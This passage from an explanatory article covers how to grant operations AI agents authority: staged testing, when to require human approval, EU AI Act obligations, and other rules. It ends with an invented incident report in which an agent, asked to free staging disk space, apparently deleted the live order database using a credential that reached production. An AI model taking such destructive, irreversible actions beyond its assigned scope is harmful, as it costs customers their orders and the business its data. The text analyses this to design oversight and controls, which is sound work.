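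The survey's central rule is that nobody should claim more for a system than its most demanding test supports. A team would start with stored data and past incidents, then move to a sandbox. Next comes shadow mode, in which the agent works on live incidents but can't change anything, and finally a small production trial with reversible actions. Before giving an agent more authority, the team should be able to answer six questions:

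- Which systems and time periods does each of the agent's claims refer to?
- Which tools can it call?
- Which of those calls change something?
- How does it express uncertainty or decline to answer?
- What confirms that the service has recovered, and what triggers a rollback?
- Which tests support the authority it would have?

The shop couldn't have said which calls change something, because a command line can run almost any command. It also had nothing to trigger a rollback.

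Under this scheme, a team also returns the agent to shadow mode if the model, its tools or the available monitoring data change materially, and restores its authority only when new tests support doing so. Microsoft's advice is looser, suggesting that teams automate the kinds of action that engineers always approve. Approvals show that engineers found the proposals acceptable, but an engineer who trusts the agent too readily could approve 50 bad ones in a row. The survey instead requires evidence that the actions worked and did no harm elsewhere.

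### What the limits cost in speed

One objection is that these limits give up the speed that makes agents worth having. An outage costs money every minute, and a person woken at four in the morning may take longer to read a request than the agent took to diagnose the fault. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, add that human review breaks down when there are many agents. They borrow a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems: whoever controls a system needs as wide a range of responses as the system has ways of going wrong. If an engineer can properly judge 20 different requests an hour, and tools that group similar requests raise that to 100, then an engineer who receives 400 an hour will end up approving requests without really checking them.

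That is a good argument against requiring approval for everything, but not against requiring it for deletions. Suppose an approval delays each action by *c* minutes, a wrong action costs *D* minutes, and the reviewer stops a wrong action in a share *p* of requests. Approval saves time overall if

*p* × *D* > *c*

If the wait for approval is five minutes and a wrong deletion loses three days, or 4,320 minutes, requiring approval saves time if it stops more than one wrong deletion in 864 requests. If an unnecessary restart causes one minute of downtime, requiring approval for restarts adds more delay than it prevents, even if every proposed restart is wrong and the reviewer stops them all. The shop should therefore let its agent restart services without approval but require approval for deletions, as long as its reviewers do catch mistakes.

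When an action is both urgent and hard to undo, such as cutting off a machine that an attacker may control, a team can approve it in advance for named machines and conditions. According to the survey, agents are likely to gain authority mostly this way, through many narrow permissions rather than one broad one. An agent with read-only access needs no approval to investigate, so these limits needn't slow diagnosis.

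Telukunta and colleagues propose giving an agent more or less freedom depending on its track record. Reliability engineers already use error budgets, which allow a service a certain amount of failure and restrict risky changes once the service has used it up. An agent could have a similar budget for bad decisions and need more approvals as the budget runs out. This suits frequent, small mistakes, but it wouldn't have helped the shop, where a single mistake destroyed the order database.

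### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, such as the shop, who use it in their work.

| Provision | Subject | What it mainly demands | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 19 | Logging and keeping logs | Records | 2 December 2027 |
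| Article 14 | Human oversight | Controls | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Deployers' duties, including keeping logs | Records and controls | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Records | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explaining certain decisions to the people affected | Reasons, in a limited sense | 2 August 2026, but not for critical infrastructure |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties, which would have applied from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new 2027 date covers systems that count as high-risk because of how they are used, including in critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

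Articles 73 and 86 of the Act may have little practical effect before December 2027. The European Union didn't postpone them, but both concern high-risk systems, and it did postpone the rules that define those systems. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems on the market by December 2027, unless their design changes significantly. Companies will have to work out whether a new model inside the same product is such a change.

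Few operations agents are likely to count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for the relevant category, critical infrastructure. First, a national government must have designated as critical the organisation that uses the system. Cloud and data-centre companies are among those that can be designated. Second, the system must be a safety component, which the guidelines tie to preventing physical harm to people or damage to property. A program that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre qualifies, but systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load do not.

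The shop's agent doesn't meet the safety condition, and the Commission's list doesn't include online shops. An agent that restarts servers for a designated cloud company probably wouldn't meet the safety condition either, even if its mistake took thousands of businesses offline. This is odd, because the guidelines give major disruption to social and economic life as one reason for having the category.

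SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system with no safety purpose can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The July amendments kept this rule. An agent that adjusts data-centre cooling to save electricity might qualify if a mistake could start a fire. The European Commission also states in its draft guidelines that human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose, so a vendor can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding an Approve button. The guidelines aren't binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

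According to Telukunta and colleagues' summary, Article 14 requires qualifying systems to be overseen by people who can interpret what the system does, intervene and override it. If an on-call engineer approves 50 requests without reading them, those approvals would be poor evidence that the company had met that standard.

Article 86 comes closest to a right to know why. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The explanation has to cover the deployer's decision and how it used the system, but the article doesn't expressly require proof of what drove the model.

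Even this right is unlikely to apply to operations agents. The European Commission's *Article 86* page shows that the article excludes the critical-infrastructure category, which such an agent is most likely to fall into. The shop's customer therefore can't use the right to find out why the agent deleted the orders.

The July amendments also let the EU's AI Office order companies to explain their AI systems and keep relevant documents. During an inspection, its officials can question staff. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, except those in the critical-infrastructure category, which stay with national authorities. The company and its staff must give these explanations, so an agent's own explanation wouldn't meet the obligation.

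### Rules from outside the Act

A bank that ran the same agent as the shop would also have to comply with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. The act requires financial institutions to keep their information technology resilient, especially systems that support critical services, according to MSP Channel's *From regulation to real-world*. It mainly requires controls. Because it covers the bank's technology as a whole, it would apply even though the agent isn't high-risk under the AI Act.

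Standards bodies are also working on the problem. Telukunta and colleagues report that an initiative led by NIST, the US standards institute, lists opaque chains of decisions among the main difficulties with agents and considers it practically impossible for people to oversee agents in real time without help. That favours automatic controls over explanations that somebody has to read. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, likewise mainly concerns controls and supporting records.

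Where no law applies, contracts can fill much of the gap. A business customer or an insurer could require the shop to keep the eight items listed earlier and to produce them after an incident.

### An incident report for the shop

The survey recommends separating facts, inferences and recommendations. The invented report below does this and also marks what the team has tested and what it doesn't know. Li and colleagues similarly label each link in a claim about written reasoning.

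- **Observed** means that a saved record or a direct check shows it.
- **Inferred** means that it follows from the evidence, but nobody has tested it.
- **Tested** means that the team changed one factor in reruns and compared the results.
- **Unknown** means that the evidence doesn't settle it.

For anything the agent wrote, only the fact that it wrote it counts as observed.

**Incident:** loss of the live order database

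**Accountable owner:** head of platform engineering

| Statement | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asked the agent to free disk space on staging. | Observed | Saved instruction |
| At 10:14, somebody or something used the `storage-admin` credential to delete `orders-db`. | Observed | Storage company's log |
| The agent issued that command. | Inferred | The agent's trace shows the same command at the same second |
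| The credential worked for staging and production. | Observed | Permissions saved at the start of the run |
| The harness didn't require approval for deletions. | Observed | Saved harness settings |
| Neither volume had an environment label. | Observed | Saved tool output |
| The missing label made the deletion more likely. | Tested | 14 deletions in 20 reruns without a label, 3 in 20 with one |
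| A label would probably have prevented this deletion. | Inferred | The same reruns |
| The agent wrote that `orders-db` was the older volume and that the runbook allowed its removal. | Observed | Written reasoning in the trace |
| The volume's age influenced the choice. | Unknown | No reruns with the ages swapped |
| The runbook's wording influenced the choice. | Unknown | No reruns with different wording |
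| The restored database has no orders from after 02:00. | Observed | Comparison with payment records |
| Somebody left the credential in the agent's reach by mistake. | Unknown | No record of who stored it or why |

| Follow-up work | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Contact every customer who has paid but has no order, and replace or refund it | Head of customer service | Today |
| Cancel the credential and give the agent its own identity, limited to staging | Security lead | Today |
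| Require approval for every deletion | Head of platform engineering | Today |
| Label every volume with its environment | Storage lead | Friday |
| Define "old" in the runbook and confine the advice to staging | Runbook's author | Friday |
| Practise restoring the database and check that customers can place orders | Storage lead | End of month |
| Rerun the agent with the ages swapped, then with the new runbook | Incident reviewer | Two weeks |
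| Find out who stored the credential and why | Security lead | Two weeks |

A real report would name the people as well as their jobs. Only the last two tasks are meant to resolve an unknown, and the other six can go ahead whatever the answers are. Rewriting the runbook takes about an hour, so it is worth doing even if the old wording turns out to have been harmless. If the shop were thinking of replacing the model, which would take far more work, it would have good reason to wait for the reruns.

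It is not yet known whether age drove the agent's choice. If it did, the agent might also pick the wrong volume in staging, where its new identity still allows deletions. The head of platform engineering should therefore keep the approval requirement at least until the reruns are finished, and lift it only if further tests show that the agent chooses the right volumes.
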